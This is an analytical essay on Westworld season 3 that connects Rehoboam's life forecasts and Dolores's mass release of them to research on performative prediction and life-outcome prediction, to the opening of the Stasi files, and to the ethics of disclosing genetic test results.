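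Perdomo shows that forecasts of this kind always exist and that a computer can find them efficiently, however people react to a prediction. He does not claim that they are good forecasts. In his example, the well-matched forecasts stay close to one half and explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster could cut the expected squared error from about 0.25 to 0.01 by announcing 0 or 1 and letting the outcome follow. In cases like this, accurate forecasting is very close to deliberate steering, and someone has to decide which outcome to steer toward.

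### Telling people their future

So far, people have acted on forecasts about somebody else. Once Dolores shows Caleb his own forecast, he can react to it too. This might seem to make forecasting hopeless, since a person can always do the opposite of what you predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for a similar reason.

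Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the public prediction, and let R(P) be what happens once people have heard it. The forecaster needs a fixed point, which is a prediction P* that satisfies R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that one exists if R is continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, so that the outcome stays within limits.

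For a single probability, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the announced forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting risk, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on or above this diagonal and ends on or below it, so if the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Caleb's risk after hearing a forecast P is 0.6 − 0.5P. If Dolores tells him 0.6, he takes it as a warning and his risk drops to 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. If she tells him 0.4, his risk is 0.4, so the forecast is correct even after he hears it. That forecast accounts for the effect of telling him, which Rehoboam's file on Caleb does not, because the machine did not predict that he would read it.

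To find P* in practice, a forecaster would have to know exactly how people react to the prediction, including how far they believe it, as Palacio-Vera notes. Incite would need to predict how much each person trusted Incite. Rehoboam uses nearly all the data there is, but Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

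The continuity requirement also fits prices better than people. A slightly different forecast might change the price of wheat only slightly, but Caleb walks away from his whole life after hearing his. Someone who always does the opposite of the likelier prediction has no fixed point, because he stays in his job if told he will probably quit and quits if told he will probably stay.

In Palacio-Vera's model, hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and trackers do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, announcing a prediction can make it come true, even though the forecaster could not have made a correct prediction in private. A forecast of mass panic might work this way.

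This weakens Serac's case for secrecy but doesn't refute it. Publishing a forecast doesn't automatically make it false, so Incite could in principle have made forecasts that accounted for people reading them. Those forecasts would have been different and much harder to make. Dolores publishes the existing forecasts, which Rehoboam made for people who knew nothing about them.

### How well anyone can predict a life

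Real research gives a fairly good idea of how hard the forecasting itself is. The largest test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the parent had lost a job. The organizers already had the answers but withheld many of them for the final scoring.

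They scored the teams with R², where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 means perfect prediction. The teams had modern machine learning and thousands of facts about each family, but their best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included losing a job. These scores were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four variables.

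This doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable, because surveys miss a lot, whereas Rehoboam records every purchase and phone call. When Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for a study published in 2024, they found that some of the error came from facts the surveys had never recorded, which better data could fix. Some also came from events after the data ended, which no amount of data about a nine-year-old would reveal.

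Germans Savcisens and colleagues had much richer data for life2vec, a model they described in December 2023. They took Danish registers of residents' jobs, incomes, addresses and medical diagnoses, turned each person's records into a sequence of events, and trained the model on these sequences much as language models are trained on sentences. They then used it to predict which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78 percent of the time on a test group in which half the people had died, and it outperformed the other methods they tried.

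News reports often made this sound like Rehoboam, but most people between 35 and 65 don't die within four years. Suppose that 2 percent do, and that the model is right about 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who survive. Out of 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 1,560 who die and wrongly flag 21,560 who don't. Only about 7 percent of the people it flagged would die. An insurer might find that useful, but it wouldn't justify refusing someone a job.

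Suicide is rarer and harder to predict. In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Most of the models classified people well overall, but for most of those that predicted deaths, no more than 1 percent of the people they flagged later died by suicide. Caleb's history puts him at more risk than most people, and Rehoboam forecasts over a much longer period than many of these models. Even so, nothing in this research comes close to the precision of Rehoboam's forecast for him.

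More recent work uses language models to imitate particular people, which is the nearest thing so far to the show's mirror world. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive, but survey answers are easier to predict than what will happen to someone in ten years.

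In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got less encouraging results from similar "digital twins", which they built from people's earlier survey answers. They compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, and the average correlation between a person and their twin was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture some differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers. Language models have improved since then, so newer twins may well do better, but they would need to be much more accurate before anyone could use them to plan a life.

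Serac uses Rehoboam's forecasts to decide what happens to people, which none of these researchers did with theirs. If Rehoboam's forecasts are far better than any in the real studies, the most believable explanation is that it helps decide the outcomes. It can predict that Caleb won't get a promotion without knowing much about him if every employer checks with it first.

The show's premise is therefore more plausible as a story about power than as a story about foresight. If every employer in Denmark acted on life2vec's predictions, 78 percent accuracy would be enough to ruin many lives, and after a few years the people it had flagged as likely to die might well be dying sooner.

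Wisconsin has used forecasts in a kinder way. For about a decade, the state has given schools a score for each student's risk of dropping out, so that staff can help those who need it. Perdomo and three colleagues studied the system in 2023 and found that it ranked students accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently based on students' schools and districts, without scoring anyone individually. For Caleb, this approach would mean offering decent work and treatment to everyone who comes home from a war like his, without trying to predict which of them will end up on the pier.

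## The release of the profiles and the disorder that followed

In the fifth episode, "Genre", Dolores sends people their profiles during a kidnapping, without any help in coping with the forecasts in them. Most people find out that the profiles exist when their own arrives.

### How the files went out

Dolores needs Liam Dempsey Jr. to open the profiles, and she and Caleb have just taken him from a party. She has already stolen his fortune, and she tells him that they will either defeat Serac together or all die. Liam tries to get away by injecting Caleb with "genre", a drug that makes the user experience the world as a series of different films. Caleb is the only ordinary person with any say in what follows, and he hallucinates for most of it. According to Collider, Liam hands over his biometric key while Serac's men chase their car.

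Signal Horizon reports that Liam says using the key would require them to be in two places at once. He assumes they can't be, but the host posing as Martin Connells carries a copy of Dolores's mind and is already walking Bernard through Incite's headquarters. Dolores passes the host the key, and he sends her Serac's file.

Dolores has also used Rico to hire two of Caleb's friends, Ash and Giggles. The group takes the subway because Serac can find them if they stop moving. On the train, Liam argues that there are things people shouldn't know about themselves, but under pressure he tells Ash and Giggles the machine's predictions for them. Giggles will be lucky to end up dead in a ditch, and Ash's brother, the promising one in the family, will come to a bad end. In The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap*, Liam protests that "our entire society is built on hope", and Caleb answers that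 the hope is false. Dolores then phones the Connells host and tells him to send everyone their file.

Passengers throughout the carriage receive their profiles on their phones. The profiles include the predicted age and cause of their death. One man learns that he has a narcissistic personality disorder and that everyone hates him, according to Doux Reviews, and a mother reads that her little girl will probably kill herself as a young woman. Some passengers cry and others start fighting. The disorder is worse on the streets when the group leaves the station.

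At Incite, the Connells host tells Bernard that the right information at the right time can be deadlier than a weapon. When Serac's people corner the host, he blows up the floor, himself and Serac's assistant. Den of Geek describes the explosion going off overhead while people panic and riot below, so at least one of the first crowds faced a bombing as well as the bad news in the profiles.

Dolores no longer needs Liam, and on a beach she asks the others what to do with him. (The Spool places this scene on a bridge, but Collider and Doux Reviews place it on a beach.) Liam begs them to let him go, since they have taken all his money, but then tells Ash that she will always be a criminal. She shoots him at point-blank range, and Caleb tries to save him but can't. The murder is a poor example of the mass release's effects, because Ash had learned about her brother on the train before the release,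 from a man who plainly despised her.

### The hospital and the streets

The sixth episode shows how the release affects a psychiatric hospital. One patient is William, a rich and violent veteran of the park, whom another of Dolores's copies has tricked into going there. His therapist is suggesting a treatment for trauma when she gets a phone alert that her profile is ready to view. The Daily Dot also places the alert during his session.

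William notices her crying as she looks at the phone. According to the Westworld Wiki, her profile predicts that she will lose her license within two years and rates her a risk for opioid addiction and affairs with patients. She also has a message from her husband, who has taken their children and doesn't want her to contact them. She apologizes to William and leaves the room. Later, as two orderlies walk him down a corridor, he sees her kill herself in her office, but the orderlies don't notice.

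The episode doesn't explain how her husband knew. If her profile was public, as the wiki describes it, he could have read it himself. If he received only his own, it may have included a forecast about his marriage. Either way, she lost her family over things she may not have done yet, and the forecast about her license could never come true.

A technician at the hospital complains that half the staff have disappeared and that it isn't safe to stay. He and a colleague keep treating William, but by the time Bernard finds him, everyone has gone and left him strapped into a simulation, presumably for days. The patients there suffered because their carers went home, not because of a riot. The episode doesn't show whether the staff left because they had read that their jobs led nowhere or because they feared for their families.

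In San Francisco, the Dolores copy posing as the Delos executive Charlotte Hale leads Hale's son past a crashed driverless car to the home of his father, Jake. Jake hasn't read his profile because he thinks the future is theirs to choose. Soon afterwards, two of Serac's men shoot a member of the Delos board in the street. When Hale objects to a killing in broad daylight, Serac tells her that the chaos will cover it up.

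By the finale, cars are burning in Los Angeles and crowds are fighting riot police. A caption over Rehoboam's ring gives the divergence there as 30 arc degrees, compared with 9 in San Francisco two episodes earlier. The season never explains this unit, but the higher figure presumably means the disorder was growing. Caleb says, "The world looks a little like a nightmare, Dolores" (quoted by the critic Collins in *“Westworld” thoughts, Season Three, Episode Eight*), and she answers that change is messy.

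Caleb needs a police aircraft to reach Incite. A riot-control robot fires tear gas, the crowd breaks through the barriers and attacks the police, and Caleb slips through the gap. The police shoot Giggles in the chest. Ash stays with him and urges Caleb to burn the place down, according to TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020).

### How much Dolores paid for

The crowd around Incite was partly organized. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 8 Review*, Dolores says that breaking this world will take money, as building it did, and she uses an app to buy guards and distractions. Giggles sends the crowd where Dolores wants it, a job he calls crowd control, and Ash is in charge of the firebombs.

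Recaps disagree about what Dolores paid for during the unrest. Doux Reviews says she paid for protests all over the city, partly to draw Serac's security away from Incite. Nerd Union's *“Crisis Theory” Westworld Season 3 Episode 8* mentions only paid guards who escort her and Caleb. The Daily Dot reports almost the opposite of Doux Reviews, saying she offered bigger fees on Rico to get the rioters out of the way. It probably confuses this with another scene, described in the Westworld Wiki, in which gunmen attack her group and she bribes their sniper to shoot his own side.

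The disorder began without Dolores's money. The first riots broke out within minutes of the release, while she was escaping, and no recap describes her paying for unrest on the train, at the hospital or in San Francisco. The safest conclusion is that she later paid an armed escort and paid people to steer at least part of the crowd near Incite. She may have paid for much more of the unrest in Los Angeles.

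### What the disorder proves about people

Serac believes that people need Rehoboam to keep them from destroying one another. The riots support this belief only if people are rioting because they have lost its guidance, and the episodes suggest at least three other explanations.

Losing Rehoboam's guidance is the least likely cause of the first riots. Rehoboam is still running throughout them, and Caleb doesn't tell it to erase itself until the end of the finale. Even if it had already been shut down, it works mainly through jobs and opportunities, which shape a life over years, so its absence wouldn't make someone smash a window ten minutes later. The years after the erasure are a much better test of whether people can manage without it.

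The bad news in the profiles explains the therapist's death and the tears on the train much better. It also fits Liam's warning that people need hope, which differs from Serac's warning. People could have hope without a machine planning their lives. If the forecasts themselves did the damage, Serac was right that publishing them was dangerous, but he had created the danger by building a system that recorded things like when a child would die, which her mother could then learn.

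Anger at the system explains the riots better. Liam claims that the looters have reverted to their "base selves", but Doux Reviews suggests that they may be rebelling to prove they have a choice. The show's makers based the riots on the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, whose participants had political demands, so this reading is probably closer to what they intended. It is also the worst explanation for Serac, because if people are rioting over the secret steering, he can't use the riots to defend it.

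Dolores paid for the riots, so they are evidence of little except that many people in Los Angeles would take the work. Their willingness does not reflect well on Serac, because Rico belongs to his side and recruits people whom Rehoboam keeps out of better jobs.

Television footage of a riot also gives a poor idea of how most people are behaving. In the Los Angeles riots of 1992, which began after a jury acquitted four police officers over the beating of Rodney King, more than 60 people died and the police made about 12,000 arrests. The county had nearly 9 million residents, so there was roughly one arrest for every 740 people. Even if there were ten rioters for every arrest, almost 99 percent of residents took no part.

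### The Stasi files

Something like Dolores's release happened in real life, though much more slowly, with the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Its files filled more than 100 kilometers of shelves and recorded people's conversations, friendships and affairs. The Stasi had secretly used this knowledge to block careers and break up groups of friends.

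After the regime fell, many politicians wanted to keep the files closed. Lothar de Maizière, East Germany's last prime minister, warned that opening them would lead to murder. His fear was reasonable, because while Rehoboam's profiles give people only a company and a machine to blame, a woman could learn from her Stasi file which of her friends had caused her to lose a job, and that friend might live nearby.

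Dissidents occupied the former Stasi headquarters in September 1990 to stop the files from being sealed in an archive. In November 1991, the parliament of reunited Germany passed a law opening the files, and the first people read theirs on 2 January 1992.

The killings de Maizière feared didn't happen. Joachim Gauck, the former pastor who ran the archive for its first decade, often pointed this out afterwards. By the time the Federal Archives took over the files in 2021, people had made more than three million applications to see their own.

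The opening of the Stasi files still hurt people. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had become a member of parliament, learned that her husband had been informing on her, and she divorced him. Another member of parliament, Gerhard Riege, killed himself in February 1992 after his work for the Stasi in the 1950s became public. Many former informers lost their jobs in public service.

The German example counts against Serac's belief that people can't bear to learn that someone has been secretly managing their lives. It counts less against his fear of a sudden release, because Germany opened the Stasi files under very different conditions. People had to apply to see a file, and Parliament had debated the rules in public. Archivists first blacked out private details about other people, and readers who wanted an informer's real name had to request that too. The Stasi no longer existed by then,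 so readers weren't learning about a power that still controlled them. Angry readers could also go to the courts or a newspaper, whereas the people of Los Angeles find the police guarding Incite.

East Germans rioted over the Stasi once, on 15 January 1990, when a crowd broke into its Berlin headquarters, smashed furniture and threw papers around. Nobody would have a legal right to read their file for almost two more years, but the crowd didn't need to know what the files contained to be furious that they existed. This makes it easier to believe that the rioters in *Westworld* were angry about more than their own bad forecasts.

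### Bad news from a genetic test

The Stasi files described the past. Genetic tests, like Rehoboam, give people forecasts, and researchers have measured how people take the news.

Robert Green and colleagues reported one of the best of these studies in 2009, as part of a project called REVEAL. They tested 162 healthy adults, each of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's disease, for a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. They then told a randomly chosen 111 of them their results, with help from genetic counselors, and didn't tell the other 51. Over the next year, the two groups had almost the same average scores for anxiety (4.5 among those who knew and 4.4 among those who didn't, on a scale that goes up to 63) and depression (8.8 and 8.7, on a scale that goes up to 60). People who learned they carried the risky version were more distressed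 about the test than people who learned they didn't, but they did no worse than the group that had been told nothing.

This is only partly reassuring. These people had volunteered and already knew the disease ran in their family. The researchers had also turned away anyone with severe anxiety or depression, which would have excluded some of the people most likely to react badly to a Rehoboam profile.

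Knowing can also do harm that a mood questionnaire won't detect. In 2014, Tara Lineweaver and colleagues studied 144 healthy older adults and found that carriers who knew their APOE result rated their own memory lower, and did worse on a memory test, than carriers who didn't know.

A positive test for Huntington's disease is closer to what the mother on the train reads about her daughter. The disease destroys the brain, usually starting in middle age, and has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and someone with a clear positive test will almost certainly develop the disease if they live long enough. In 1999, Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues published reports on 4,527 people who had been tested at 100 centers in 21 countries. After testing, 44 of them, or just under 1 percent, had killed themselves (five people), attempted suicide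 (21), or gone into hospital for psychiatric reasons (18).

All five people who died already had symptoms of the disease. Seven of the 44 had received good news, which can be hard to absorb for someone who has planned their life around dying young. The danger was greater for people who were unemployed or had recently had psychiatric problems. Rehoboam keeps such people out of work, and they learn why when Dolores releases the profiles.

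The centers may have missed some cases after losing touch with patients, but a rate of 1 percent is still low for such terrible news, and most doctors consider it acceptable for the sake of letting people choose. Five suicides among 4,527 people is about one in 900. If Dolores's release gave 4 billion people bad profiles and the same proportion killed themselves, about 4.4 million would die. This estimate is crude because Huntington's disease itself raises the risk of suicide and most profiles presumably contain milder news. But the clinics had such low rates after carefully preparing their patients, whereas Dolores released the profiles without preparing anyone.

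Clinics that test for Huntington's normally see people several times before giving a result. A counselor asks why they want to know and what they will do if the news is bad, encourages them to bring someone, and reminds them that they can stop at any point. Some do, even after giving blood. Those who continue get the result in person and have further appointments afterwards.

Dolores left all of this out, and by telling everyone at once she made it almost impossible for anyone else to provide it. A man who had just read that everyone hated him might ordinarily have called a friend or seen a therapist, but now his friend was reading that he himself would die at 52, and the therapist was reading about her own future in front of a patient. The therapist could at least have helped some of her patients through their profiles if she had received her own a month after they did.

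### Whether Dolores should have told them

Caleb has doubts soon afterwards, before he boards the plane with Dolores. She tells him that people have a right to know, and that he had wanted to know too. He answers that maybe he isn't like other people.

Many people prefer not to know. Doctors who counted the results found that more than 80 percent of British adults at 50 percent risk of Huntington's disease did not take the test for it between 1993 and 2014. When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, published his genome in 2007, he asked the scientists to leave out his APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's, because his grandmother had had the disease. Many Germans who expected the Stasi to have a file on them have never applied to see it. When the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock asked such people why, some said they were afraid of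 finding out that a friend or relative had informed on them, and others said the past no longer mattered.

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects this choice for health information. It entitles people to any information collected about their health and requires others to respect their wish not to hear it.

The philosopher John Harris and the legal scholar Kirsty Keywood argue that autonomy can't support a right to ignorance, because people need information to run their own lives. Someone who refuses to learn that she is ill can't decide what to do about it. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno replies that choosing not to know is itself an autonomous choice, as long as the person makes it for herself and her ignorance doesn't endanger anyone else.

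Andorno's version doesn't support Liam and Serac, who wanted to keep everyone ignorant without asking them, but it does count against Dolores. She didn't quite force anyone to read a profile, since the therapist only got a notification that hers was ready, and Jake left his alone. But a notification in the middle of a working day gives people little choice when they have no idea what is in the file. Even someone who refuses to look can't stop a husband or an employer from finding out.

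Harris and Keywood's argument is much more convincing when applied to the system itself than to its forecasts. People can't object to Rehoboam or take Serac to court unless they know he is using it to steer their lives. A person might reasonably prefer not to know when she will die, but it would be odd to claim a right to stop everyone else from finding out who is running the world. Dolores had an excellent case for publishing the fact that Rehoboam was controlling people's opportunities, and a good one for letting people ask which opportunities it had closed to them. She should have held back its forecasts of their lives until they asked for them and there was someone to help them.

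The daughter on the train complicates this. Doctors generally don't test children for adult-onset diseases if nothing can be done in childhood, so that the children can decide for themselves later. A forecast of suicide is different, because a mother who knows about the danger may be able to prevent it. That is a good reason to tell the mother, but in a doctor's office, with a plan for what to do next.

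An optional release would have had its own problems. Suppose every profile came with a score from 0 to 100, the scores were evenly spread, and people could choose whether to show theirs to employers. An employer would assume an applicant who withheld their score was average, at about 50, so everyone above 50 would have a reason to show theirs. The average among the rest would then be 25, so everyone above 25 would show theirs too. Before long, only people with the worst scores would have nothing to gain by showing them, and employers could infer a low score from an applicant's refusal. A right not to know therefore gives little protection unless the law also stops employers from asking. In the United States, a 2008 act bars most employers from asking about genetic tests.

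Dolores's best excuse is that she had little time. Serac's men were closing in on the Connells host, and she might never have had access to the files again. She couldn't wait for a parliament to pass a law or for clinics to train counselors. She may also have thought that nobody would believe a general announcement, since Caleb had shrugged when she told him that Incite collected everyone's data.

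A transcript of a conversation from his childhood shook Caleb before he had heard anything about his predicted death. Dolores could have sent everyone a similar page from their own past, with a list of the jobs Rehoboam had kept from them and the records on Serac. That would have proved the same thing and probably made people just as angry. As far as the season shows, leaving out the forecasts would have taken no extra time, and Dolores would only have had to tell her copy to omit them.

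Dolores also had a use for the disorder. A copy of her talked about information as a weapon while he was releasing it, and in Los Angeles she paid to keep the crowds where she needed them. Serac deserves much of the blame, because he had the files made and would never have let people see them in a gentler way. Dolores was right to expose the system, but she wronged the mother and the therapist by sending them forecasts they had not asked for and did not need to read to be free of Serac.

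## Which side the show takes

Dolores hurts many people by releasing the profiles, and the show never holds her accountable. She is a martyr by the end of the finale, and Salon (2020) says she leaves the story as "humanity's liberator". But in the same episode Rehoboam forecasts human extinction if her plan goes ahead, and by the end of the fourth season humanity has almost died out. The writers seem to agree with Dolores about what was wrong with Rehoboam, but they also make Serac at least partly right about what would follow.

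### How the finale treats Serac and Maeve

The finale makes Serac pathetic as well as wicked. When Maeve hears Rehoboam feeding him his lines through the earpiece, she calls him a puppet. Stamp's *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap* quotes his reply, "I choose to listen. To obey." After Caleb takes control of the machine, Serac lies bleeding on the floor and begs it to speak to him, calling it "brother". Hardly anyone watching will want to be on his side, though he could still be right that a war is coming.

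Maeve changes sides without refuting Serac. Earlier in the episode she makes the best argument for his position, telling Dolores that "no one's free as the dead" and accusing her of building an abattoir for humans. She then learns that Serac is a mouthpiece, and when she walks away, he threatens her with the device that lets him freeze her, according to the Westworld Wiki. In a memory she and Dolores share, Maeve also becomes convinced that Dolores wants humans to live. None of this shows whether humans can survive without Rehoboam. When Caleb asks why she helped him, Maeve jokes that she was built "with an affection for hopeless causes", which suggests she doesn't expect the plan to work.

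The scene after Rehoboam erases itself works as a celebration, but it borrows from strange sources. Maeve tells Caleb that this is the new world and that he can be whoever he wants in it. TV Tropes' *Westworld S 03 E 08 Crisis Theory* points out that she said the same thing in the first season, when she ran the saloon. Back then it was a sales pitch for the freedom to do anything to a host. She and Caleb watch buildings explode across Los Angeles while Pink Floyd's "Brain Damage" plays. Several reviewers recognized the ending of *Fight Club* (1999), in which a man watches skyscrapers fall because of a plot he set in motion while out of his mind.

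### The forecast of extinction

Serac gets Caleb to ask Rehoboam itself where Solomon's strategy will lead, TVLine reports. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained*, Rehoboam forecasts mass deaths over the next 6 to 10 years, then population collapse, and the end of humanity within 50 to 125 years. Time and TV Obsessive also give 125 years. Since the story takes place in 2058, the mass deaths would come by about 2068 and the end between 2108 and 2183.

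Rehoboam forecasts what will happen if Caleb uploads the strategy, but he probably never does. The Spool says the upload goes ahead, but Stamp says it doesn't, and the Westworld Wiki describes Serac crushing the drive under his heel. Rehoboam instead receives the program hidden in Dolores's memory, which puts Caleb in charge. If the strategy contained anything other than that program, the forecast may not apply to what Caleb then does.

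Den of Geek avoids this problem by arguing that the strategy was never really a plan. On this reading, the strategy only removes Rehoboam, and people left to act on their own then destroy themselves. This is the most likely interpretation, because no recap mentions any other step.

The season also gives viewers a reason to doubt Rehoboam's judgment, though perhaps by accident. Abigail Nussbaum, who writes the blog Wrong Questions, points to how Serac exposes the copy of Dolores posing as the Delos executive Charlotte Hale. The copy recorded a message for Hale's young son during a crisis, and Serac says that, according to Rehoboam, the real Hale would "never" have done this. But an earlier episode shows the real Hale recording a message for her son while gunmen attack the park. Serac correctly identifies the copy, but his reasoning rests on a false claim about Hale. Nussbaum complains that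 the show never reveals whether this is a plot hole or a sign that the machine's analysis is worthless. If Rehoboam can be this wrong about one well-documented woman, there is some reason to doubt its forecast for the whole species.

Bernard accepts the forecast's conclusion anyway. In a motel room, he tells the host Stubbs that the collapse was always coming and that Serac and his brother had only been holding it off. He hasn't yet entered the Sublime, where he hopes to learn what comes afterwards, and no recap says he has seen Rehoboam's projections. He is giving his own opinion, though nothing in the finale contradicts it.

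### Why delaying cuts both ways

If Bernard is right, Serac has taken away people's freedom without giving them what he promised in return. The best argument for restricting their lives was that survivors might later regain their freedom, and that argument fails if no one survives.

But a delay can be worth having. Doctors only delay death, and nobody thinks this makes medicine pointless. If Rehoboam put off the end by 50 years, about 6.5 billion people would be born who would otherwise never have lived, assuming today's rate of about 130 million births a year. Many people already alive would die of ordinary causes instead of in a catastrophe.

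A delay also gives people time to look for a way out. Serac uses some of that time to pursue the Delos data, which he hopes will improve the machine. But his treatment of outliers works against the search. If every future Rehoboam can predict ends in collapse, any escape has to come from something it can't predict. Outliers are the people most likely to do something it didn't predict, and Serac has put thousands of them in cold storage, including his brother, who did most of the work on Rehoboam's predecessor.

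Bernard's conclusion also gives Caleb the weak excuse that he changed only the date of the collapse. A nurse who switched off a dying patient's ventilator couldn't defend herself by saying that the patient would have died eventually. The patient could refuse the ventilator, though, and most people would respect that, because some people would rather have a shorter life on their own terms. Humanity might make the same choice about Rehoboam, but neither Serac, who imposed it, nor Caleb, who shuts it down, asks people what they want.

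### How Dolores recruited Caleb

Dolores put Caleb in a position to decide this. In the finale, she tells him she chose him because of something he did years earlier. Delos had rented Park Five to the American armed forces, who trained soldiers there by having them fight hosts. After one exercise, in which Caleb's unit rescued a group of hosts that included Dolores, another soldier suggested raping the women. Caleb talked the others out of it.

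Den of Geek remarks that protecting the hosts, as Caleb did, is arguably the least anyone should expect of a person, while Time counts it among the reasons he is one of the few good people in the story. It does reflect well on him, since he had no idea the hosts could suffer and had nothing to gain by protecting them.

Caleb also didn't know that Delos was using the soldiers' headgear to record what they did, just as it used guests' hats in Westworld. According to TV Tropes, Dolores had seen the profile that Delos built from this data. So she picked Caleb much as Rehoboam had rejected him, by reading a secret file on him, predicting what he would do, and arranging his life around the prediction.

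The finale doesn't explain how Dolores arranged her meeting with Caleb. Connells's men had hired him that night, and she could hardly have planned to be shot. Perhaps she only made sure that he got the job through Rico, but then he would have been working for her enemies.

Dolores keeps a good deal from Caleb after that. Stamp thinks he doesn't know she is a host until he has to take the pearl out of her head. In Los Angeles, armed men she hired through Rico call him "sir" and treat him as their leader. Doux Reviews (2020) sympathizes with his confusion at finding that someone else has put him in charge of a subversive movement. He learns of the extinction forecast from Serac, and when he asks Dolores why she would do this, she is wired to Rehoboam and can't answer.

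Dolores's own account of her motives isn't very comforting. According to the Westworld Wiki, she says in the memory she shares with Maeve that she had been torn between killing all humans and destroying their civilization to see what replaced it. Even the milder option would have killed a great many people. She says she chose it because she remembered moments of kindness.

Many critics didn't believe in this change of heart. Film Inquiry objects that Dolores despises humanity for seven episodes and then turns out to have been saving it. Nussbaum asks when she ever cared about humans except as a threat to her. Bernard, who knows her as well as anyone, believes until late in the season that she is arranging for a human to end humanity, because she has a sense of "poetry" (quoted in The A.V. Club).

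### Whether Caleb chooses freely

Dolores tells Caleb that the people who built the systems controlling hosts and humans assumed that humans have no free will. "Free will does exist, Caleb," she says, but it is very hard. Den of Geek reads choice as the episode's theme and says Caleb matters because he makes choices, not because he is a good soldier.

By the time Caleb decides what to do with Rehoboam, most of Dolores's deceptions have come out. He has seen the forecast and knows that she used him. Maeve has told him why Dolores picked him, and Dolores, whose memories are gone, can no longer pressure him. Her manipulation got him into the room but doesn't explain his decision.

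Dolores seems to have left Caleb a real alternative. The program hidden in her memory puts him in charge of Rehoboam, though she could have made it erase the machine instead. As far as the episode shows, Rehoboam would have kept running if he had told it to. In a 1969 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who will secretly force someone's decision, but only if that person is about to decide the wrong way. Frankfurt argued that if the man never has to step in, the other person is still responsible for the decision. Caleb is freer than the person in Frankfurt's example, because nobody in the finale is waiting to overrule him.

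Dolores expected Caleb to decide her way, but predicting someone's choice isn't the same as making it for him. She was also taking a risk, because Serac's staff had altered Caleb's memory after the exercise in Park Five, and she couldn't be sure he was still the man who had stood up to his unit.

Caleb's choice is probably free, but that doesn't make it a good way to settle the matter. If a lawyer picked a juror from a secret file, gave him a small army, and kept the most important evidence from him until the last few minutes of the trial, the juror might still vote as he thought right, but no court would let the verdict stand. Caleb is deciding for everyone on earth, straight after a gunfight, and his only qualification is that Dolores trusted him. For a moment he has the same arbitrary power over people's lives that Serac had, though to his credit he gives it up at once.

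Dolores gives up power too. She doesn't take control of Rehoboam herself. She has also hidden the key to the Sublime in Bernard's mind because she didn't trust herself with it, while Serac never shows such self-doubt.

### Life after Rehoboam

The fourth season (2022) begins seven years after the third (Meinecke, 2023, *Review of Westworld, season 4*). That gap should make it a good test of whether people can manage without Rehoboam, and in about 2065 they seem to. Caleb has a wife and a daughter, despite the entries on marriage and children in his profile, though he still works in construction.

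Then Hale, the copy of Dolores, who has come to hate both humans and her own human-looking body, takes over. She spreads a parasite, which The A.V. Club calls her "disease", that lets her control people through sounds broadcast from towers. Caleb dies trying to stop her, seven years after Rehoboam forecast that he would kill himself in 10 to 12 years, so nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

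The story jumps forward another 23 years, to about 2088, when Hale rules the world. Humans in her city follow storylines for the amusement of visiting hosts. Dolores, who has lost her memory, writes these storylines without knowing that they control anyone. Hale can make everyone on a street stop moving, so her humans are in loops as fully as hosts once were.

The writers treat the orderly world Hale has built for her hosts as a horror for them as well as for humans. According to The A.V. Club's *A battle brews on Westworld*, some of the hosts choose death over living in it. This is probably the clearest sign in the series that its makers don't believe in a perfectly planned society. But Hale runs her world out of contempt for humans, whereas Serac wanted them to survive, so her cruelty doesn't prove much about him.

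Hale's enforcer is a host copy of William, the violent veteran of the park. Near the end of the season, he turns on her and uses her system to make humans and hosts everywhere kill one another. TV Tropes says the command also seems to destroy the tower, so that nobody can reverse it. A few people are still alive in the finale, but The A.V. Club describes humanity's days on earth as "numbered".

Rehoboam forecast the end of humanity, but the end that comes in the fourth season doesn't show that it was right. It comes about 30 years after the erasure, about 20 years before the earliest date Rehoboam gave, and has a different cause. If Den of Geek is right about Solomon's strategy, Rehoboam had forecast that people left to themselves would destroy themselves. Instead, Hale takes control of them before they have the chance.

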